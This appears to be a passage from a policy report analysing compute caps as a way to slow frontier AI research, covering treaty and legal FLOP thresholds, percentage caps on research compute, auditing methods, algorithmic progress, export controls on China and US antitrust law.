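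Even a perfect definition would not limit the number of runs. The 100,000 chips in the example could complete about a dozen runs a year, each just under 10²⁶. A lab could also continue its other research while holding off on big runs, as Anthropic did. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a "software overhang", in which unused improvements pile up and could cause a sudden burst of progress when large runs resume. Other developers could steal the improvements in the meantime.

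### Limits in treaty proposals and thresholds in law

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI through international agreements. Four of them set limits on compute:

- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025)
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025)
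- *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025)
- *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025)

These are designs for treaties between states, which would have inspectors, customs officers and courts to enforce them. No government has adopted any of them. The third column shows how long the 100,000 chips in the example would take to reach the threshold for each ban.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Time to reach the ban | Requires a license or monitoring above | Bans computing faster than |
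|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 10²² FLOP | No limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | No limit | No limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 9½ months | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 9½ months | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. Under Scher and colleagues' limit, the example run would have to stop within its first day. Their proposal would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips.

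Miotti and colleagues propose the same 10²⁷ FLOP limit as Aguirre, but their limit on speed makes their proposal much stricter. If the speed limit refers to rated speed, it allows a cluster of about 10,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit allows 100,000 H100s, the same number as in the example cluster.

Current laws use similar thresholds to trigger safety requirements rather than to limit compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and require large developers above it to publish safety plans and report incidents.

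None of these laws forbids a larger run. The lab in the example would pass the European threshold on its third day and the Californian one on its 29th, but it could keep training as long as it met its duties. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a California bill introduced in December 2026, AB 1, would lower the state's threshold to 10²⁵ and strengthen the duties. It would still use the threshold to decide which developers the law covers.

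A threshold of this kind can be rough. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of risk even where no law sets a number. Crossing a reporting threshold by mistake only means filing some reports. A cap forces a developer to stop, which gives it a reason to argue about utilization, precision and what counts as a run.

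### Counting chips

A cap on the chips a lab owns would most closely match a limit on scholarships, because a chip has an owner and a sales record. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips and that only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips in the world and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

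Finding the buildings is harder. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking just for the largest data centers. A satellite can usually pick out a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (a unit that expresses different chips as a number of H100s), because its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site of 100 fits entirely in a 12-meter container. One program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site in its test that used more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, and missed all of the smaller ones.

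A hidden site could break a strict cap much sooner than a loose one. A site with 10,000 H100s could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. It would need nine and a half months to break a limit of 10²⁶, and someone might reveal the site in that time. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that an owner could hide 10,000 chips or more, perhaps as many as 100,000. This danger is probably smaller in an agreement among American labs than in a treaty, because the labs buy huge numbers of chips from companies that keep accounts.

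A cap on chips used would also cover rented chips, because it would count every hour a chip works for the lab, no matter who owns the chip. The 90-day run in the example would use 216 million chip-hours. Cloud companies already measure these hours to bill their customers, so a lab would struggle to hide rented chips without a cloud company's help.

Neither kind of chip count separates research from other work, so both are a poor fit for a cap meant to slow research. A lab that reached its limit could turn away customers to keep its researchers fully supplied, and AI development might hardly slow.

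### A cap on the share spent on research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), who both work with the AI Futures Project, proposed in November that labs cap only the compute they use for capabilities research, at 15 percent of their total from January 2027. Labs could use the rest for customers, safety research and checks for misuse.

They count compute as capabilities research if it does anything to make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That includes training models, running experiments, creating and filtering training data, and using AI agents internally for such work. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a lab can't get large capability gains from compute it has put in another category.

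The example compares a lab today with the same lab after it has moved some of its compute. The first row includes serving customers whose conversations the lab then uses for training.

| Use of compute | Today | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

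A cap of 15 percent would go further than the example does. This lab would have to cut its capabilities research by 77 percent.

The proposal has four steps. First, the lab logs every job on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also includes the code and data, and a link to any AI agent that started the job. For a customer's request, the log includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange will be used in training. It also includes the conversation, unless the lab has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

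In the second step, the lab converts the hours to H100-equivalents, and AI systems and people sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The lab also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips and new ones not yet switched on.

Next the lab publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. Larsen and Dean propose that it also explain the method, the conversion rates between chips, the likely error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that are not capabilities research, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. They suggest that labs put these figures in the safety plans that California already requires, and later in financial reports, where a false statement has more serious consequences.

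In the last step an outside auditor verifies the figures.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement, by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they would use the time to negotiate something more durable. They published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

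A separate formula suggests that a delay of this size is plausible. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If labor stays the same and research compute falls from 66 to 15 percent of the total, progress slows to 51 percent of its former speed, so a year's work takes about two years.

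AI agents now do some of that labor, and they run on the same capped compute. If they did all of it and their number fell in proportion to the compute, progress would drop to 23 percent of its former speed. So the delay depends heavily on how far away the intelligence explosion was and how much of the research AI was already doing.

Labs could also set minimums for other uses of compute instead of a maximum for research. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the government require labs to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities. Labs would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with a few exceptions, so a lab that counted capabilities research as safety research would be giving it to its rivals. The publication rule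 would avoid much of the argument about which research counts as safety, but it might also discourage labs from running safety tests on their newest and most secret methods.

Another choice is whether the cap should always apply. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would first define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and would encourage labs to move compute elsewhere only after that research crossed a threshold. This would restrict labs less if the danger turned out to be small. But rivals would have to agree both on how to count compute and on when the threshold had been crossed, and each would have a reason to conclude that its own research was still below it.

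A lab could also combine a cap with a wait like Anthropic's 14 days. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that a cap is about as good as a wait or slightly better, and that ideally a lab would use both. The cap slows research immediately, while the wait has more effect later, when new models do more of the research.

### What the auditor has to find

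Lifland explains that an auditor must check both that a lab uses its declared compute the way it says and that it has no undeclared compute. A lab could keep honest logs at every declared data center and do its forbidden research at an undeclared one, so even a percentage cap requires a full count of chips.

An auditor can check a declared job by running part of it again. The lab saves copies of its model at intervals during training. The auditor takes one saved copy, trains it on the recorded data to the point of the next save, and compares the result with the lab's next copy. A close match is good evidence that the lab ran the job it declared. A match would not show what the job was for, since an experiment on making models honest can use much the same code as one on making them more capable.

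The descriptions of randomly sampled projects could help expose disguised capabilities research. Suppose such research takes up a tenth of the compute a lab reports under other kinds of research. The chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects is disguised is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If the disguised work takes up only 2 percent, the chance falls to 45 percent for one report, but over a few months of fortnightly reports, at least one disguised project is almost certain to be sampled. Someone would still have to recognize the disguise from the description. If readers did so half the time, they would have about a 79 percent chance of catching the larger deception from one report.

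Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version of their method could withstand a lab determined to cheat. They worry most that a lab would do research on outside compute or label capabilities work as something else, partly because it could do either without lying outright. They argue that with further safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure.

The size of the possible error depends on what the 6 percent is a share of. If it is 6 percent of the reported figure, a lab that reports 15 percent is using at most 16 percent. If it is 6 percent of all the lab's compute, the true figure could be 21 percent, which is 40 percent more research than the cap allows. For a lab with 2 million chips, that error would be 120,000 chips, and the whole 3.1 × 10²⁶ training run in the earlier example would fit within it.

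The error need not ruin the agreement, because a cut from 66 percent to 21 percent is still large and every lab would have the same room to cheat. But if the cap were much tighter than 15 percent, the possible error would be at least as large as the allowance.

Auditors also need a way to work in a data center when they don't trust its owner and must not see its secrets. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes one. All traffic in and out of the lab's machines passes through the auditor's device, which stores a kind of sealed fingerprint of the encrypted data. The auditor later picks an output at random, and the lab has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well. A better prediction leaves less room to hide the results of undeclared work in the output.

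Much of this technology still needs development. In August 2026, IFP recommended that a US government center and the industry form a consortium to build and test it and to arrange construction of a fully verifiable data center. Labs that started a cap in January 2027 would have to rely mainly on logs, interviews and auditors with wide access to their offices.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes limits on inputs as attractive because they are easy to measure and agree on, but also as seemingly fairly easy to game. However, only total compute is easy to measure. If a cap covers only compute used for a particular purpose, someone has to judge what each computing job was for, as the College Sports Commission has to judge whether a payment to a quarterback was really for an advertisement.

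### An equal number or an equal percentage

The NCAA gave every top-level football team the same 85 scholarships, however rich its college was, but Larsen and Dean would give every lab the same percentage, which would keep the largest labs ahead.

In this example, one lab has 2 million chips, another has 500,000, and each uses 66 percent of its chips for capabilities research. The equal cap in the last row is set so that the two labs together do as much research as they would under the percentage cap.

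| | Research chips at the larger lab | Research chips at the smaller lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1,320,000 | 330,000 | 4 to 1 |
| 15 percent each | 300,000 | 75,000 | 4 to 1 |
| 187,500 chips each | 187,500 | 187,500 | 1 to 1 |

In the raffle model, the larger lab would win 80 percent of the time with no cap or with the percentage cap, and half the time with the equal cap. The leading labs are therefore more likely to accept a percentage cap, and an agreement without them would not slow frontier development. Even under an equal cap, the smaller lab would probably not catch up completely, because the labs would still differ in talent, data and methods.

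A percentage cap also rises as a lab adds chips, whereas a cap set at the same number of chips for every lab stays fixed until the members vote to change it. If the larger lab in the example doubled its chips to 4 million, its research allowance would double to 600,000. If its total grew to 4.4 times its original size, it could do as much research as it did before the cap. That would take a little over two years if its total doubled every year. A percentage cap gives labs another reason to buy chips, because every 100 they add let them use 15 more for research, and customers may pay for the other 85.

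Labs also differ in how they use their chips today. A company that spends 30 percent of its compute on capabilities research would have to halve that research to meet a 15 percent cap, while one that spends 66 percent would have to cut it by more than three quarters. The cap would favor companies with many customers. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move compute from research to serving users, and adds that cynics might say Meta is better at the latter. A new lab without a product would be in the worst position, because it would have to rent out most of its chips, use them for safety research or leave them idle.

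### A percentage cap in a California bill

On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, presented SB 27, which would cap the percentage of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The cap would take effect on April 1, 2027, but the bill does not yet give the percentage. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Mowshowitz supports the bill and rejects the charge that it would protect the leading labs, because its main restrictions would apply only to them.

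Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the sponsors of SB 27, also support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). They think it could gain about a year if things go very well. Their objections are mostly about measurement. The cap leaves out models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a lab might do much of its research with smaller models. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example could train such a model in under three days.

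The bill also counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a lab has two types of chip that do equally useful research, but one has twice the rated speed of the other. If the lab chose to count rated speed, it could put its research on the slower-rated chips and do twice as much within the same cap. Formula One teams got the same advantage from AMD's "Fangio" chip. Larsen and Dean's published conversion rates would at least let outsiders see such a choice.

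The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation, or a percentage of its worldwide revenue if that is more. But independent checks of the compute figures would not begin until October 1, 2028, and the regulator could not audit them before then, so for the first 18 months the state would have to rely on the labs' own reports of how much research they were doing.

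## Renting, moving and replacing compute

A football player can hold a scholarship at only one college at a time, and he plays in front of a crowd. But a chip can do research for one lab this month and serve another company's customers the next, in a building owned by a third. Better methods also let labs build an equally good model with fewer chips each year, and football has no close equivalent.

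### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A limit on the chips a lab owns would hardly affect OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the leading labs. They own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Both rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use their parent companies' chips but get only part of the supply. Google rents out much of its compute or uses it for other purposes, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

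| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.3 to 2.2 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.0 to 2.5 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.8 to 1.7 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta's AI lab | 996,000 | 0.6 to 1.6 million | Parent company |
| xAI | 615,000 | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Parent company (SpaceX) |

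Renting lets a lab grow fast. OpenAI used about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 17 times as many two years later.

Anthropic's contracts are unusually visible because it is preparing to sell shares. Its prospectus describes plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the first half of 2026 it spent only $482 million on property and equipment, but it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that would begin after June 30 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). If Anthropic had spent the whole $482 million on chips at $30,000 each, it would have bought about 16,000, little more than 1 percent of the number it was already using.

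Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Its own customers can leave at any time, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A cap on total compute could therefore leave Anthropic paying for idle chips. A cap on research compute alone would let it use those chips to serve customers, so a lab with contracts like these has good reason to prefer a research cap.

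Rivals also rent compute to each other. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026). In July, Anthropic was reportedly discussing a $10 billion lease with Meta (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal*, 2026). With so much capacity changing hands, a count of chips on one day would be a poor measure of a lab's compute over the year, so a cap would have to count chip-hours over a whole period.

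### Counting each chip once

Suppose company B owns a million chips and rents 300,000 of them to lab A. If a cap covers only the chips each company owns, all million count toward B's cap and none toward A's. If it covers only the chips each company uses, 300,000 count toward A's cap and 700,000 toward B's. The second rule is fairer, but an auditor has to rely on A's own report of the 300,000.

A workable cap would therefore count each chip-hour against the lab that used it, and require both the lab and the chip's owner to report it. The auditor could then compare the two reports, and the owner could stop supplying a lab that had used up its allowance. The cap would also need a rule like Formula One's on contractors, to prevent a lab from having another company do capped research and hand over the results.

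A lab's compute is harder to count when partners sell its models. Microsoft, for example, uses its own computers to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. The lab may not control this compute or be able to move it to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic pays for the compute partners use to run its models, but OpenAI did not, at least before 2026. Epoch AI follows each company's accounts when deciding whether to count this compute, and that choice may change its estimates by 10 to 25 percent.

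Under a percentage cap, that choice would affect how much research a lab could do. A lab that uses a million chips could put 150,000 of them into research under a 15 percent cap. If it could also count 200,000 chips that a partner runs, its research allowance would rise to 180,000 without the lab gaining any chips of its own. The simplest remedy would be to leave out of the total any compute that the lab could not switch to research.

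### What a cloud company can observe

A cloud company bills customers for chip-hours, and it can also measure how much electricity their chips use and how much data goes in and out. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that outside measurements such as power use probably wouldn't be enough to identify the work if a government was trying to hide it. Temporary access to the code might make it possible to identify the work. A lab that depends on its cloud company would find it harder to refuse such access than a government would.

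Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow external link can still answer customers in text, but it cannot efficiently exchange the much larger updates that chips share during a big training run. A cloud company could rent out such groups for customer service and, without reading anyone's code, be fairly sure that nobody was combining them to train a frontier model.

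That would help enforce a cap on large runs but not a cap on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. But labs need far more to find out which ideas still work in a large model.

The cloud companies' records may also become less useful to an auditor. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports that Anthropic has discussed leasing up to a gigawatt of capacity directly from a data-center developer, as part of an effort to rely less on cloud companies. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power, a gigawatt would run about 900,000 H100-equivalents, three quarters of what Anthropic was using at the end of that year. For capacity leased this way, the auditor would need records from the developer,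 the power company and whoever supplied the chips.

### Training in many places at once

A lab can split a training run among data centers that are far apart, which is called distributed training. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have as many chips as the 100,000-chip cluster in the previous section's example, although slow links between them would probably waste some of the computing. A rule that applied to the user, rather than to each data center separately, would count all 100,000 chips together.

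For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than buildings. When American labs rent from large companies, an auditor can add up their compute mostly by collecting bills. Sites abroad would count the same way, but a foreign cloud company might not answer to the auditor, so each lab would have to promise to obtain its suppliers' records.

A treaty between governments faces a harder problem, because a government might own undeclared chips. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that better distributed training could force inspectors to monitor much smaller groups of chips, which would be more intrusive. For now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of that computing power at the end of 2025.

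However, most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs, according to another Epoch AI analysis. Others already use most of that compute, but a newcomer with enough money could outbid them for some of it. A cap on five named labs would therefore leave plenty of compute for a sixth.

### How long a fixed cap would bind

A cap on the FLOP in a training run limits the number of operations, but researchers keep finding ways to get more from each one. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model as good as one that would previously have taken 3 × 10²⁶. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, though it also includes better training data.

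Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, based on the falling price of using open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, from a 2024 study. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for developers matching a level others have already reached. One reader objected that this result depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

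Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) probably has the best current estimate, because it tries to cover all training, including the later stages that most studies miss. The estimate is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The author says these numbers are rough and might be different if he made the estimate on another day.

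Suppose labs agree never to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run, the size of their largest runs today, because a model that would now take 10²⁷ FLOP might be dangerous. If training efficiency triples every year, then after n years a run at the cap can match one that would take 3ⁿ times as much compute today. Labs could train that model within the cap once 3ⁿ = 10, which takes about 25 months. If efficiency improves tenfold every year, it takes 12 months.

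The delay is shorter still, because labs would also need time to reach that level without a cap. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With efficiency also tripling each year, uncapped labs would gain 15-fold a year and reach that level in 10 months, so the cap delays them by 15 months.

| Efficiency gain each year | Months to the dangerous level with the cap | Months without it | Delay in months |
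|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 3 times | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 times (best guess) | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 50 times | 7 | 5 | 2 |

To keep that model out of reach, the labs would have to lower the cap as fast as their methods improved. If methods improved tenfold a year, a cap of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 10²⁴ after two years, which the example cluster would reach in only seven hours. Barnett warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if progress continued until a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could in principle still find and collect untracked chips.

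### Whether a cap would slow the improvements too

The table assumes that methods would improve just as fast under a cap, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress depended on labs using more and more compute. One of its experiments compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. As Epoch AI describes the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Labs therefore gained more from the transformer as they made their runs larger, and a cap would end that source of progress.

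If a cap reduced the yearly gain from algorithmic progress from 10 times to 3 times, the dangerous model would arrive after 25 months rather than the seven it would take without one. The delay would be 18 months, compared with five if the yearly gain stayed at 10 times. How much a cap slows algorithmic progress could therefore matter more than the exact number of FLOP it allows.

The evidence for such a large slowdown is thin. The paper extrapolates from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs 100,000 times as large. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that newer models score higher than older ones trained with about the same compute. But the labs that made these models could use ever more compute for experiments, so their progress does not show what would happen if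 a cap covered experiments too.

Better data probably accounts for much of the improvement. Labs now filter their training data heavily, use AI models to generate some of it, and spend billions of dollars on data. A cap on training runs would give them a reason to spend more, much as colleges could spend money on coaches that they could not offer to players.

Labs can also do more with a model after pretraining. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, which teaches a finished base model to reason and carry out tasks, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer had been. They work partly by using more compute on each question. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that this would weaken laws based on the size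 of training runs. It would also weaken a cap on research compute, because a lab could sell its customers better answers by letting the model think for longer. But the extra compute costs money on every question, so it is an expensive substitute for a better model.

Research by AI systems is the hardest of these effects to predict. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, added code that would have taken very high effort on about 2 percent of working days in the spring of 2025 and 8 percent a year later. Once AI does most of the research, better models could speed up the work on their successors. But human and AI researchers both have to test their ideas, and labs spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If experiments are the bottleneck, a limit on all research compute would slow both kinds of researcher, while a limit on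 single training runs would not. This is a strong argument for capping the share of compute that goes to research.

Scher goes further and argues that a lasting halt would have to restrict research as well as compute. For companies, that would mean agreeing on which ideas their employees could work on, which is much more intrusive than limiting chips.

### China and the export controls

US export controls are something like a test of a compute cap. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese labs did not agree to this limit, and it has no fixed number, but it has left them with much less compute than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis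 that projects Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Chinese labs have obtained some restricted chips anyway. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, those servers would contain about 62,000 chips, less than 4 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

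Renting may matter more than smuggling. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Anthropic explains that export controls cover the sale of chips but not their remote use, so any Chinese company that can pay the rent can do this. A cap on labs would have the same gap if it counted only the chips they own.

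Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a lab benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the compute a lab needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The savings shrink as the distilled model gets smaller. R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics test. A distilled model of nearly the same size scored 72.6 percent, and one less than a twentieth as large scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do better on tests than in general use.

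So far the controls have not produced a steadily growing American lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

Then in July the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3. That week the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Popularity there partly reflects low prices, and most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter. But the American lead had also become less clear on benchmarks, according to the commentator scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

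People disagree about why Chinese labs have stayed so close. Anthropic credits their talent but attributes their progress mainly to loopholes in the controls and to distillation. It has an interest in the answer, since it competes with these labs and has accused three of them of distilling Claude. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as incredibly inventive with far less computing power. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sees a cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead with a new idea and others work out how to copy it, which distillation helps them do faster. Epoch AI suggests that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the compute gap has.

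These explanations can all be partly true, as a rough calculation suggests. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute should be 12 months behind, and a lab with about a quarter should be seven months behind. To shorten the first lab's lag to seven months, rented chips, smuggling, copying and distillation would together have to multiply its effective compute by about 2.6, which is well within Epoch AI's guess for distillation alone. Nobody knows the ratio of compute between the two countries' labs, so this shows only that the numbers are plausible.

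When critics call the controls a failure, defenders usually reply that compute still limits Chinese labs. Every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, by Epoch AI's measure. Executives at leading Chinese labs name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint, according to Anthropic, and Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening. Anthropic also argues that finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, so a lab cannot simply use better algorithms in place of compute. Epoch AI, which has less at stake, likewise doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. On this evidence, the controls have kept Chinese labs behind, but by months rather than years.

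A cap on the leading labs could work better than that record suggests. The export controls slowed the followers but not the leaders, so the followers always had a stronger model to copy. A cap on the leaders would leave the followers less to copy.

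## Whether antitrust law would allow the labs to agree on a cap

A cap would be an agreement between competitors to limit themselves, even if it counted every rented chip correctly. Such agreements are suspect under American antitrust law, and four subscribers to AI services have already sued over an alleged agreement much vaguer than a cap. On September 18, 2026, they accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The complaint dates most of the alleged coordination to September 12. Amodei published his first essay on pacing that day, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within hours. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions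 worth less. As of early October, no court had certified a class, according to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026).

### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing harm against benefit as they did in *O'Bannon*. They apply the per se rule to agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, condemning them without asking why the companies made them. If a judge applied the per se rule to a compute cap, a plaintiff would have to prove little more than the agreement, and the labs could not argue that the cap had made a catastrophe less likely.

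The legal scholar Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring such cases. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and a jury finds that a cap made a year's subscription worth 5 percent less. The subscribers' losses would total $240 million, and because antitrust law triples damages, the labs would owe $720 million.

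The subscribers' suit looks weak on whether there was an agreement. Executives who praise a proposal in public have not promised one another anything specific. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by rivals is not enough to sustain such a suit without something to suggest that they agreed on it. A signed numerical cap would prove the agreement for the plaintiffs.

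### Output, input or safety standard

Courts look at what an agreement does, whatever its members call it. A court could treat a compute cap as a limit on output, a limit on buying an input, or a safety standard, and that classification could decide the case.

A cap on research compute does not directly limit how much AI a lab sells. The lab in Larsen and Dean's example moves much of its compute to serving customers, so it could sell more of its current models, perhaps at lower prices. Customers would lose by waiting longer for better ones. Felstead's definition of an output restriction covers agreements to limit the development of products as well as their production. A loose precedent is the Justice Department's 1969 suit against the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without a trial, so no court decided whether the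 per se rule applied.

A cap on the number of chips each lab owns would look more like a buyers' cartel, as the NCAA's pay limit did in *Law v. NCAA*, and chipmakers would have a reason to sue. A cap on the share of compute used for research would be easier to defend on this point, because each lab could still buy as many chips as it liked.

The labs would want a court to treat the cap as a safety standard. Industries often set technical standards, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge standards bodies under the rule of reason for that work. But an ordinary safety standard sets requirements for the product. A carmaker can meet a brake standard by building better brakes, whereas a lab that found a much safer way to do research would still have to keep to the 15 percent cap.

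A court would most likely see a research cap as an agreement to slow innovation. The labs' best argument against applying the per se rule would then be that judges have never dealt with a compute cap. The Supreme Court has often said that courts should know a type of agreement well before condemning it outright.

### A league needs rules, but a lab does not

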